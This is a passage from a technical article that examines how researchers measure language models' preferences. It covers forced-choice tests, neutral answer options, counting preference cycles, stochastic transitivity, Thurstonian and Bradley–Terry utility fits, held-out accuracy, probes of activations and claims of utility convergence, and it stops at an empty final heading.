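Researchers would first have to check that the model prefers $3,100 to $3,000 in a direct comparison, and a car with $100 to the same car alone. Otherwise, the extra $100 is too small to affect its choices. They could then compare $3,100 with the car, and the car plus $100 with $3,000. The original attitude looks like a gap if neither addition changes the result, and like indifference if both do.

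Noise makes the test harder to interpret. If a model's valuation of the car varies widely from one reply to the next, the extra $100 would raise the choice probability only a little, even if every reply came from a complete ranking. Detecting an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about 1,600 trials of each question (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level), and the preference graphs use only twenty. Reading the probabilities directly would avoid the sampling error, but a very small change could still come from either a gap in the ranking or a variable valuation.

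### Does a forced answer express a preference?

Critics of the method object more generally that a language model's answer might reveal almost nothing about what the model would do if the choice ever came up. The same can be true of people. A person asked whether she would prefer to receive a horse or for the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by 2% might think the question makes no sense, or want neither, and pick one only because she has to.

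The usual reply is that economists often use forced choices with people, and that people with no preference also tend to pick at random or always take the first option. Averaging over both orders of the options turns either habit into a tie, which is the correct result if the person is indifferent. But whether the person is indifferent is the point in dispute. Someone who rejects the question or can't rank the options may answer in exactly the same way, and the statistical model will treat her as indifferent too.

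Another reply is that meaningless answers would not form a coherent ranking, whereas many models' answers largely do. This argument supports the strong edges better than the weak ones, since random answers would be unlikely to produce the same winner in both orders. But a model can answer consistently by following a rule of thumb that has little to do with its other behaviour. Consistent answers show that something stable produces them, but we have to look at other tasks to find out whether it affects anything else.

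The instruction to reply with a single letter also makes it hard to see when a model rejects the question. Buchanan and Foster measure the share of probability a model puts on the permitted letters and call it completeness. Most models score close to 1, but Llama 3.1 70B puts about a quarter of its probability elsewhere. The score measures how well a model follows the format more than it measures completeness in the decision theorist's sense. A model that can't compare any of its options could still score 1 by always naming a letter, and the remaining probability might fall on formatting symbols as well as refusals.

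### Offering a third answer

An alternative is to let the model say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs from a list of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In one version the models had to pick a value, and in the other they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In the second version, the models gave one of these neutral answers in between 48.2% and 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced-choice version of the same questions would have recorded a winner for nearly all of them.

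The two neutral answers seem to match indifference and a preferential gap, but "Depends" is ambiguous. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, so the answer may only mean that the question lacks detail. A preferential gap would remain even if the question included that detail. The models picked a side more often in some concrete dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly did so, but variants of Mistral 3 8B still gave neutral answers in nearly every case.

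Mahajan and colleagues also found signs that forced answers on weak pairs add noise. They compared each model's ranking of the values with a second ranking based on its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the first ranking left out pairs on which the model preferred to stay neutral. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because so few decisive answers remained.

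Other studies differ on how much a neutral option changes the results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "Skip" option to tests of social bias, and models' preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. When models didn't skip, their choices were similar to those in the forced version. By contrast, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that a neutral option significantly changed a model's apparent preferences between human lives in different countries. The effect probably depends on how many of the forced answers come from pairs without a clear winner.

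But models don't always use a neutral option correctly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a list of someone's preferences and asked questions that the list didn't always answer. Because the preferences were in the prompt, the researchers knew when "there is not enough information to decide" was the right answer. Offering that answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise pairs that the list did not rank, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose it for pairs that the list did rank.

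When the models compared bundles of items that the stated preferences left unranked, they nearly always picked the bundle with the single best item, even if the other contained twenty items. They seldom mentioned that this rule was their own assumption. If models fill gaps in their own preferences the same way, there may also be gaps behind some high-confidence edges, because a fixed rule produces the same winner every time.

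The position of the answer options also affects neutral answers. In the Korean study, reordering the options made a model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items. The overall abstention rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the switches would not show up in the average. A graph that allows a third answer therefore needs more orders of presentation than one that allows only two.

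Researchers can check whether a model uses a neutral answer properly by including cases where they know it applies. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does this for simulated users. The prompt may say that a user is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model must then report that preference, choose for the user between two options, or choose from a menu that includes an indifferent answer. For a model's own preferences, a pair of identical outcomes could serve the same purpose, since "equal" would be the only correct answer.

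## How are preference cycles counted, and how many are found?

The smallest preference cycle has three outcomes, so researchers usually look for cycles in groups of three, or triads. A model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers can count cycles using either a single answer for each pair or the outcome the model picks most often in each pair. These two counts can be very different.

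### Cycles among single answers

Suppose we ask a model once about each pair from x, y and z. The three answers can form a cycle in either direction (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse). The model gives each answer independently, so the chance of a cycle is

p(x,y)·p(y,z)·p(z,x) + p(y,x)·p(z,y)·p(x,z).

For a model that tosses a coin each time, both products are 1/8 and the total is 25%.

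Suppose a model has a perfect ranking, x above y above z, and picks the higher outcome in 90% of trials for every pair. By the formula, the chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If the model picks the higher outcome 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. In general, if it picks the higher outcome with probability c for every pair, the chance of a cycle is c(1 − c).

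The cycle probability therefore reflects both contradictory preferences and uncertainty. If a model's ranking stayed the same but its confidence in every pairwise choice rose from 0.8 to 0.99, its cycle probability would fall from 16% to 1%.

| Chooser | Confidence of each edge | Cycles among single answers | Cycle among majority choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.5 | 25% | no majority |
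| Perfect ranking | 0.6 | 24% | no |
| Perfect ranking | 0.9 | 9% | no |
| Perfect ranking | 0.99 | 1% | no |
| True cycle | 0.6 | 28% | yes |
| True cycle | 0.9 | 73% | yes |

This measure separates a perfect ranking from a true cycle well only when the model's confidence is high. At a confidence of 0.6, the two differ by only four percentage points.

### Cycles among majority choices

The alternative is to draw an arrow between each pair of outcomes, pointing to the one the model picks more often, and then look for cycles. If the model has a perfect ranking, arrows based on its true choice probabilities form no cycles, however weak its preferences are. But a majority over twenty trials can point the wrong way. If the model has a perfect ranking of three outcomes and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability 0.6, the observed majorities will form a cycle about 8.5% of the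 time.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count these cycles, which they called circular triads, without going through the triads one by one. Every triad without a cycle has exactly one outcome that beats both of the others. An outcome with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so for n outcomes,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all outcomes.

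In the earlier example where the umbrella beats the kayak, the kayak and the parrot each have two wins, and the bicycle and the umbrella each have one. The formula gives 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2 circular triads, the same number found by inspection.

Kendall and Babington Smith also compared the count with the largest number possible. For four outcomes the maximum is two, so a single reversed arrow reached it. For 50 outcomes, at most 5,200 of the 19,600 triads can be cyclic, and coin tosses would produce 4,900 cyclic triads on average. Random choices therefore come close to the maximum, and any real preference will reduce the count.

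The formula requires an arrow for every pair, so it works for the lists of 50 outcomes that some later studies use, but not for the graphs of 500 outcomes in which 93% of pairs have no arrow.

### The result below 1%

Mazeika and colleagues sampled triads at random from each model's preference graph and computed the probability of a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, "dropping below 1% for the largest LLMs". The correlation between MMLU scores and the logarithm of the cycle probability was −0.79.

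The paper does not make clear which kind of cycle was counted. It refers readers to Appendix C for the procedure, but in the NeurIPS version that appendix discusses the study's limitations, and the procedure does not appear elsewhere. The phrase "probability of a cycle" suggests the formula for single answers. If that formula was used, at least part of the decline could come from rising confidence, which correlated even more strongly with MMLU scores (0.87).

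The NeurIPS version adds log probabilities of a cycle for GPT-4o (−1.61) and for a simulated model that answers at random (−0.484). If these are base-10 logarithms, as in the paper's chart, the probabilities are about 2.5% and 33%. GPT-4o is then well above 1%, although it was among the most capable models in the study. The lowest mark on the chart's scale is −2.0, or 1%, so no model can be far below 1%.

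The 33% figure is odd, since coin tosses should put 25% of triads in cycles, and no complete graph of 500 outcomes can have a share much higher than that. The researchers may have divided the number of cyclic triads by the number of non-cyclic ones, which would give one third for coin tosses. This method would barely change the figure for GPT-4o.

Newer models give some support to the downward trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the task they chose. When the models chose which of two Quora questions to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). The trend was similar for GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, but it was no longer significant without the models that had a strong position bias.

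This sensitivity to position bias makes sense because the design calls for one choice per pair, with the two options in random order. A model that always picks the first option would therefore choose at random with respect to content, and about a quarter of its triads would be cycles. Weaker models might look less coherent partly because they have a stronger position bias. Wang and colleagues also found that preferences grow stronger with capability, which could explain part of the decline in cycles too.

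### Why random triads are an easy test

An outcome in a triad can be part of a cycle only if it wins one of its two comparisons and loses the other. The asteroid that devastates the Earth should lose both, so a triad that contains it will almost never be a cycle, even if the model is completely undecided between the other two outcomes.

Most random triads from a varied list are similarly easy, because at least one outcome is far from the others in value. If a model ranks 500 outcomes, only 2.8% of triads have all three members within 50 places of one another.

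A chooser can answer many pairs at random and still produce few cycles. Suppose it tosses a coin whenever two outcomes are within 50 places of each other in its ranking, which happens for 19% of all pairs, and otherwise always picks the higher one. With one answer per pair, only about 1.4% of random triads would form a cycle, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o. With twenty trials per pair, its average confidence would be about 92%, close to the 90.3% that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

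A cycle probability near 1% is therefore good evidence that a model has a rough ranking of a varied list, since random answers would produce far more cycles, but weak evidence that it ranks similar outcomes consistently. There are 20.7 million triads among 500 outcomes, so a 1% rate means about 207,000 cycles, and these would mostly involve outcomes of similar value. A harder test would draw triads from outcomes close together in the ranking and compare the number of cycles with the number that uncertainty alone would produce.

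### Transitivity for probabilities

Transitivity can also be stated in terms of choice probabilities. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, each form of stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for p(x,z). The last column shows that minimum when p(x,y) = 0.7 and p(y,z) = 0.8.

| Form | p(x,z) must be at least | Minimum in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 0.5 |
| Moderate | the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | 0.7 |
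| Strong | the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | 0.8 |

If p(x,z) is 0.6, these choices satisfy only the weak form. At 0.75 they satisfy the weak and moderate forms, and at 0.9 all three. At 0.4 they satisfy none, and the majority choices form a cycle.

An ordinal utility function requires only weak stochastic transitivity. If this condition holds for every triad, we can give each outcome a number so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when p(x,y) ≥ 1/2. But a model that always chooses at random also passes this test, because every probability equals 1/2 and every outcome can have the same number.

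The strong form follows if choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two fixed scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, which turns score differences into probabilities through a logistic curve. If x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then the gap between x and z is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so the choice between x and z must be at least as decisive as the other two choices. Chawla and colleagues test seven models against this requirement.

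A model with a consistent ranking can still violate strong transitivity. Suppose it picks $3,100 over $3,000 in 99% of trials and is evenly split between $3,000 and a car. Strong transitivity would require it to pick $3,100 over the car in at least 99% of trials, but the extra $100 might well raise the figure only from 50% to 55%, because the two sums are easier to compare with each other than with a car.

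The Thurstonian model can describe this case because it gives each outcome its own variance, so the car's value can vary much more than the money's. The model's choice probabilities always satisfy moderate transitivity but can violate strong transitivity. A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against a fixed score with equal noise for every outcome, but not necessarily against a ranking.

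Statistical tests of weak transitivity usually assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. With few trials, a model can pass because the data are too noisy to expose a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead assumes that at least one triad violates weak transitivity, and rejects that assumption only if there is strong evidence for a ranking. Such evidence is hard to obtain when a model has many near-ties, because a tiny change in a probability near one half can turn a ranking into a cycle.

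### One ranking or several?

A majority cycle doesn't prove that the chooser ever has cyclic preferences. Suppose that before each answer, a chooser draws one of three rankings at random, each with a probability of one third:

- kayak, parrot, umbrella
- parrot, umbrella, kayak
- umbrella, kayak, parrot

Two of the three rankings put the kayak above the parrot, two put the parrot above the umbrella, and two put the umbrella above the kayak. The majority choices therefore form a cycle in which each option beats the next 2/3 of the time, even though the chooser had a transitive ranking each time it answered. Voters with these three rankings would produce the same cycle in an election.

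Researchers call this a mixture model. For up to five outcomes, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every triad satisfies

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

The three rankings above give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. The condition can also fail when weak transitivity holds. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 0.9, then at least 80% of the rankings must put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. If p(x,z) were only 0.6, the condition would fail, even though the majority choices form a ranking.

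### Splitting a graph into a ranking and a remainder

In 2011, Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published HodgeRank, a method that measures how strong the inconsistencies are relative to the ranking. Counts and pass-or-fail tests do not measure this. HodgeRank splits the preference strengths on the edges of a graph into two parts. The ranking part consists of differences between scores, with one score for each outcome. The cyclic part is the remainder, which runs around loops in the graph.

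Let the strength of a preference between two outcomes be the log-odds of the more frequent choice. Suppose the kayak beats the parrot by 2, the parrot beats the umbrella by 2, and the kayak beats the umbrella by 1. If these strengths were differences between scores from a single set, the kayak would beat the umbrella by 2 + 2 = 4.

When every pair has an edge, an outcome's best-fitting score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of outcomes. The kayak's score is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, the parrot's is (−2 + 2)/3 = 0, and the umbrella's is (−1 − 2)/3 = −1.

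| Pair | Observed margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| kayak over parrot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| parrot over umbrella | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| kayak over umbrella | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The cyclic part runs from the kayak to the parrot to the umbrella and back to the kayak, with a strength of 1 on each edge. The squares of the observed margins add up to 9, of which 6 belong to the ranking part and 3 to the cyclic part. By this measure, a third of the graph is cyclic, even though its majority choices form a perfect ranking. The choice probabilities are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73, which satisfy weak transitivity but violate moderate transitivity. A large cyclic part may therefore reflect preference strengths that do not add up, rather than conflicting directions.

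HodgeRank also works when some pairs are missing. If every pair has an arrow, any longer cycle implies at least one cycle of three, so checking triads is enough to detect a contradiction. In an incomplete graph, a model might prefer the kayak to the parrot, the parrot to the bicycle, the bicycle to the umbrella and the umbrella to the kayak, without having compared the kayak with the bicycle or the parrot with the umbrella. Checking triads would miss this cycle, but it appears in HodgeRank's remainder. This could matter for graphs with 500 outcomes, where very few triads have all three edges.

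*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related split to train models on people's preferences between responses. It gives each response a single score for the ranking part and a list of numbers for the cyclic part, because a single score cannot represent a cycle.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Random triads rarely produce cycles, but psychologists have long used options that do. In 1969, Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from sets of five. In one set, the first gamble gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, the second an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so a person may pick the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is easier to see, so the same person may pick the last over the first,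 which completes a cycle.

Tversky found consistent cycles of this kind, but he had selected participants whose earlier choices suggested such cycles. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined his data and data from more than twenty other studies of people and animals. They argued that much of the evidence was compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings. So people may not be a clear example of intransitive choosers, even when the gambles are designed to produce cycles.

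In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three of Tversky's sets and two newer ones. Half were base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and half were chat or "instruct" versions. They presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, such as fractions or percentages for the chances. They repeated each question with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices in total.

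For each model, gamble set and format, the study tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. It counted a violation when unrestricted choice probabilities predicted the data more than about three times as well as the condition being tested, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Only 11 of the 600 tests showed a violation, one of weak stochastic transitivity and ten of the mixture model. Seven of the violations came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model. Six occurred when the question gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

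This result is encouraging for transitivity, but random answers would also do well on the benchmark, because choice probabilities near one half fit a mixture of rankings. Song and colleagues note that only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five gambles satisfy the mixture model, so data that clearly fall within it count strongly in its favour. A language model that always picked "Gamble 1" would also pass, because pooling the two presentation orders makes every pair a tie. The data favoured the mixture model for all the base models, but this may reflect weak preferences rather than coherent ones.

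### Cycles that disappear when researchers average

Some of the same researchers later applied similar tests to newer models and moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. The researchers took six sets of examples, at different levels of severity, from an existing collection. They presented each set to every model in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. They read the probabilities directly from the models, so there was no sampling error.

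The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Every edge also reached a confidence of 0.9 in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. The mixture model fitted 13 sets.

A set fails if even one of its 35 triads is a cycle, so a pass rate of 60% is better than it may look beside a cycle probability below 1%. If the direction of every arrow were random, only about one set in 400 would pass. The models' choices clearly had some structure, but it often depended on the order of the options. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

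Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over all twelve of its sets. Four of the five models now had perfect rankings, and the rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Llama 4 still had cycles in 11 of 35 triads, more than the average of about nine expected from coin tosses.

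They conclude that averaging created a ranking that was not in the choices themselves. That seems right for averages over different examples, since a model might reasonably judge a mild betrayal and a severe one differently. It is less clear for averages over the two presentation orders, because averaging can remove a position bias that hides a real preference.

Analyzing each order separately can also mislead, because position bias can look like a ranking. If every pair of principles is shown in the order of the researchers' list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as its ranking, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking almost completely reversed. A cycle count is therefore most informative when researchers report it for each order as well as for the average.

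## How is a utility function fitted, and what does a good fit show?

Almost every preference graph contains some contradictions, so a utility function rarely reproduces a language model's choices exactly. Researchers therefore find the closest utilities with a statistical model that allows for noise. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on how people compare things.

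In this model, each time the chooser faces a pair, each outcome gets a random utility drawn from its own normal distribution (bell curve), and the chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw. The distribution for outcome x has mean μ(x), which is the outcome's fitted utility, and standard deviation σ(x), which measures how much the draws vary.

### Fitting one edge, then many

The draws for x and y are independent, so the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chooser picks x when the difference is positive, which gives

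p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

In the invented example, a model picked the kayak over the parrot in 16 of 20 trials. Since Φ(0.84) is about 0.8, the formula matches this edge when the difference in means is 0.84 times the square root of the summed variances. If both standard deviations are 1, the kayak's mean must be 1.19 higher than the parrot's. If they are 2 and 1, it must be 1.88 higher. A single edge therefore determines only the ratio of the difference in means to that square root, and separating the means from the standard deviations requires other edges.

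With many edges, no set of values will match all of them, so the fit needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is the likelihood, which is the probability that the statistical model assigns to the answers the researchers observed. If the chooser picked x in k of n trials, the edge contributes

k ln p(x,y) + (n − k) ln(1 − p(x,y))

to the logarithm of the likelihood. For the kayak and the parrot, this comes to −13.9 if the predicted probability is 0.5, −10.5 at 0.7, −10.0 at 0.8 and −10.9 at 0.9. The best value is at 0.8, as we would expect, but 0.7 is nearly as good, so the program can move the prediction slightly to improve the fit elsewhere. It adjusts all the means and standard deviations until the total over all edges stops improving.

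The choices don't determine the means and standard deviations uniquely. Adding 10 to every mean leaves the differences between means unchanged, and doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves their ratios unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix a zero point and a unit, for instance by setting the average of the means to 0 and one of the standard deviations to 1. For 500 outcomes, this leaves 998 of the 1,000 numbers free. Fixing the scale doesn't establish whether the distances between the means measure how much more one outcome is worth than another.

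Outcomes that always win or always lose cause another problem. If the asteroid loses every trial, the likelihood keeps rising as its mean falls, and no finite value is best. The program has to stop somewhere or penalise extreme values, and the method it uses will partly determine the asteroid's fitted utility, though the asteroid will still rank last.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each outcome one score s, with no variance, and a logistic curve takes the place of Φ:

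p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

The difference between two scores is then the log-odds of choosing x. For the kayak and the parrot, the odds are 16 to 4, so the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose the same model picks the parrot over the bicycle 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, 4 × 7/3 = 9.33, and predicts that the kayak will beat the bicycle in 90.3% of trials. A Thurstonian model with equal standard deviations predicts 91.4%. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish these predictions, so the choice of curve hardly matters. Giving each option its own variance matters much more. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every standard deviation at 1, so its Thurstonian model behaves almost exactly like Bradley–Terry.

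A simpler method would be to rank outcomes by their share of wins. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, a 2026 study of exam questions, notes that Bradley–Terry, unlike win counting, estimates all the scores together from all the comparisons. This is especially important for the preference graphs of 500 outcomes, where the selection procedure mostly pairs outcomes of similar utility. A very good outcome may win only slightly more than half of its comparisons there, and a joint fit accounts for the strength of its opponents.

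### What the Thurstonian model can express

The square root in the formula is always positive, so p(x,y) is above one half exactly when μ(x) is above μ(y). The predicted majority choices therefore follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle, since a cycle would require μ(x) > μ(y) > μ(z) > μ(x).

If the data contain a majority cycle, the fit must mispredict the majority choice in at least one of its pairs or predict a tie there. Suppose the kayak beats the parrot, the parrot beats the umbrella and the umbrella beats the kayak, each in two thirds of trials. With equal standard deviations, the best fit gives all three the same mean and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Letting the standard deviations differ allows a slightly better fit. If the umbrella's is very large, the fit predicts nearly 0.5 for both of its pairs, and the means of the kayak and the parrot can be set to predict the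 observed 2/3 for theirs. A large fitted variance may therefore be a sign of contradictory choices rather than a variable valuation.

The separate variances also allow violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Consider these three outcomes:

| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| z | 0 | 0.1 |

The formula gives p(x,y) = Φ(0.2/3.00) ≈ 0.53, p(y,z) = Φ(0.8/0.14) ≈ 1 and p(x,z) = Φ(1/3.00) ≈ 0.63. Strong transitivity would require p(x,z) to be at least as large as p(y,z), which is almost 1. Although x has the highest mean, its draws vary so much that it often loses even to z. If the chooser compares all three pairs equally often, y wins about 74% of its comparisons and x only 58%. So the outcome with the highest fitted utility isn't always the one that wins most often.

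Moderate transitivity, by contrast, always holds. Write s(x,y) for the square root in the formula. Suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, and let t be the smaller of the two ratios inside Φ. Then

μ(x) − μ(z) ≥ t · (s(x,y) + s(y,z)) ≥ t · (σ(x) + σ(z)) ≥ t · s(x,z).

The ratio for x and z is therefore at least t, and p(x,z) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities.

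The independence assumption is more restrictive than it looks. A large standard deviation for the car can explain why an extra $100 in cash barely changes a choice between the car and $3,000. But suppose the chooser nearly always takes the car plus $100 over the car alone, while adding the $100 barely changes how often she takes the car over $3,000. With a large standard deviation for the car, the model can't reproduce her near-certain preference for the car plus $100 over the car alone, because it draws their utilities separately when in fact they rise and fall together. This could matter for lists that contain many variants of the same outcome.

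### Held-out accuracy

Researchers usually judge a fit by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the predicted and observed choice probabilities give the same winner. Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. Accuracy correlated with MMLU scores at about 0.76. The scale of their chart starts at 65%, so even the weakest models apparently scored well above chance.

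Part of the rise probably comes from models becoming more decisive. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the higher-ranked outcome in only 60% of trials. The majority over twenty trials will then match that ranking about 81% of the time, counting ties as half right, and no set of utilities can predict the majority more accurately. At 70% the limit is already about 97%, so it matters only for weak preferences, but small models have more of these.

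A more recent replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It used four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes each and held out 5% of the pairs.

| List | Average accuracy | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, by religion | 98.6% | 97.6% to 100% |
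| Lives saved, by animal species | 93.7% | 91.6% to 95.9% |
| Lives saved, by country | 93.4% | 89.1% to 95.2% |
| Political policies | 92.1% | 88.9% to 95.8% |

The first three lists vary the number saved as well as the group, so a model can answer many of the questions by picking the larger number. Within each group, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number. The list of policies has no such numbers, so it is probably the most informative. Its average is close to the 92.0% for GPT-4o on the much more varied list of 500.

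Model size had no clear effect on accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. Each accuracy comes from 459 to 701 held-out pairs, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The missing trend may also be due to the temperature. Zhou and Ackerman set it to 0, which removes the sampling noise that would otherwise lower the accuracy of less decisive models.

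The figure for GPT-5.1 is similar. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked it in German about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The fitted utilities matched 92.8% of the majority choices. Autenrieth describes no held-out set, so this is probably accuracy on the data used for fitting. With so many pairs and only 286 free parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs should be close to this.

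### Can researchers read utilities inside the model?

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to some quantity, here the fitted utility.

Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and trained probes to estimate its Thurstonian mean and variance. They then used these estimates to predict the models' choices between pairs. Accuracy stayed near chance for Llama 3.2 1B but approached that of the ordinary fitted utilities for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes did better on later layers than on early ones.

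Probing provides a different kind of evidence from the choices, because the model processes a single outcome with no alternative beside it. If a probe can still predict the outcome's utility, information about the outcome's rank is present before any comparison.

But a probe can match the utilities it was trained on even if the model's activations don't represent them. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per layer for each token, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can match almost any list of 500 utilities. The test is therefore convincing only if it includes outcomes left out of the probe's training, and Mazeika and colleagues don't specify whether theirs did. The poor result for Llama 3.2 1B is somewhat reassuring, because that model also has more activations per layer than there were outcomes, but its preferences may have been harder to predict.

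A probe might also pick up how pleasant a text sounds, which may not drive the model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) controls for both problems. It fits utilities to models' choices between tasks, trains probes on one set of tasks and tests them on another. It also compares the probes with a text encoder, a separate program that represents a task's content without access to the model's activations. Finally, it changes the activations along the direction the probe identifies and checks whether the model's choices change. This last step matters most, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. The study concludes that the direction represents the model's evaluation of a task, at least in the two models it examined, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B.

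### Do different models have similar utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of 21 models. They treated each model's 500 utilities as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. The researchers call this utility convergence and suggest that it comes from overlapping training data.

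A second analysis grouped each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities varied within each group. This variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. That figure overstates how regular the trend is, because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths out differences between individual models.

A drop in random error could also produce some of the convergence. Suppose two weak models have identical underlying rankings, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities is random error. Their fitted utilities would correlate at only about 0.5. As models become more decisive, the error shrinks and the correlation rises, even if their values never change.

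High similarity is also less surprising on a list where nearly everyone would agree about many outcomes, such as the asteroid. The method can still detect disagreement. When the researchers had a model play various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump.

Newer models seem to agree about contested questions as well. Zhou and Ackerman list the highest and lowest outcomes for each of their seven models, which come from six developers in the United States and China, though they did not set out to measure convergence. Expanding the Child Tax Credit is among the top three policies for five of the models, and a total ban on abortion is among the bottom three for at least five. These are only the extremes of each ranking, and the models may still rank the middle differently.

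### Is a good fit cheap?

When the list of outcomes is very short, it is nearly always possible to find utilities that fit a fixed set of choices. With N outcomes, the Thurstonian model has 2N − 2 free parameters to explain N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Three outcomes give four parameters for three pairs, and four outcomes give six for six. The pairs outnumber the parameters only when there are five or more outcomes.

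With 500 outcomes, the utility model has 998 free parameters to fit 8,965 compared pairs, which is a much more demanding test. Some of those parameters will still fit chance patterns in the data. If a language model answered at random, the fitted utilities would, by a rough calculation, reproduce somewhat under 60% of the choices used to fit them.

Testing on held-out pairs removes this advantage, which is why the random model scores only 50.3%. The utilities have to predict answers that were not used to fit them, which they could not do if the answers contradicted each other. An accuracy of 92% is therefore evidence that one ordering summarises most of GPT-4o's choices on this list. The objection fails here, although it still applies to studies that report only how well utilities fit the data used to produce them.

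The test shows that some stable scale lies behind the answers. This is less than the phrase "value system" suggests, because the scale could be almost anything. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* concerns models' judgments about which of two exam questions is harder. If scores fitted to such judgments predicted new ones accurately, we would conclude that the model judges difficulty consistently, but we would not call the scores its utilities. A model that answered every preference question by guessing what most people would say could also reach high held-out accuracy.

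The test also includes new pairs but no new outcomes. On average, each outcome in a held-out pair has already appeared in about 36 other comparisons. The fitted utilities can't predict anything about an outcome missing from the list unless a probe supplies a utility for it.

### What accuracy hides

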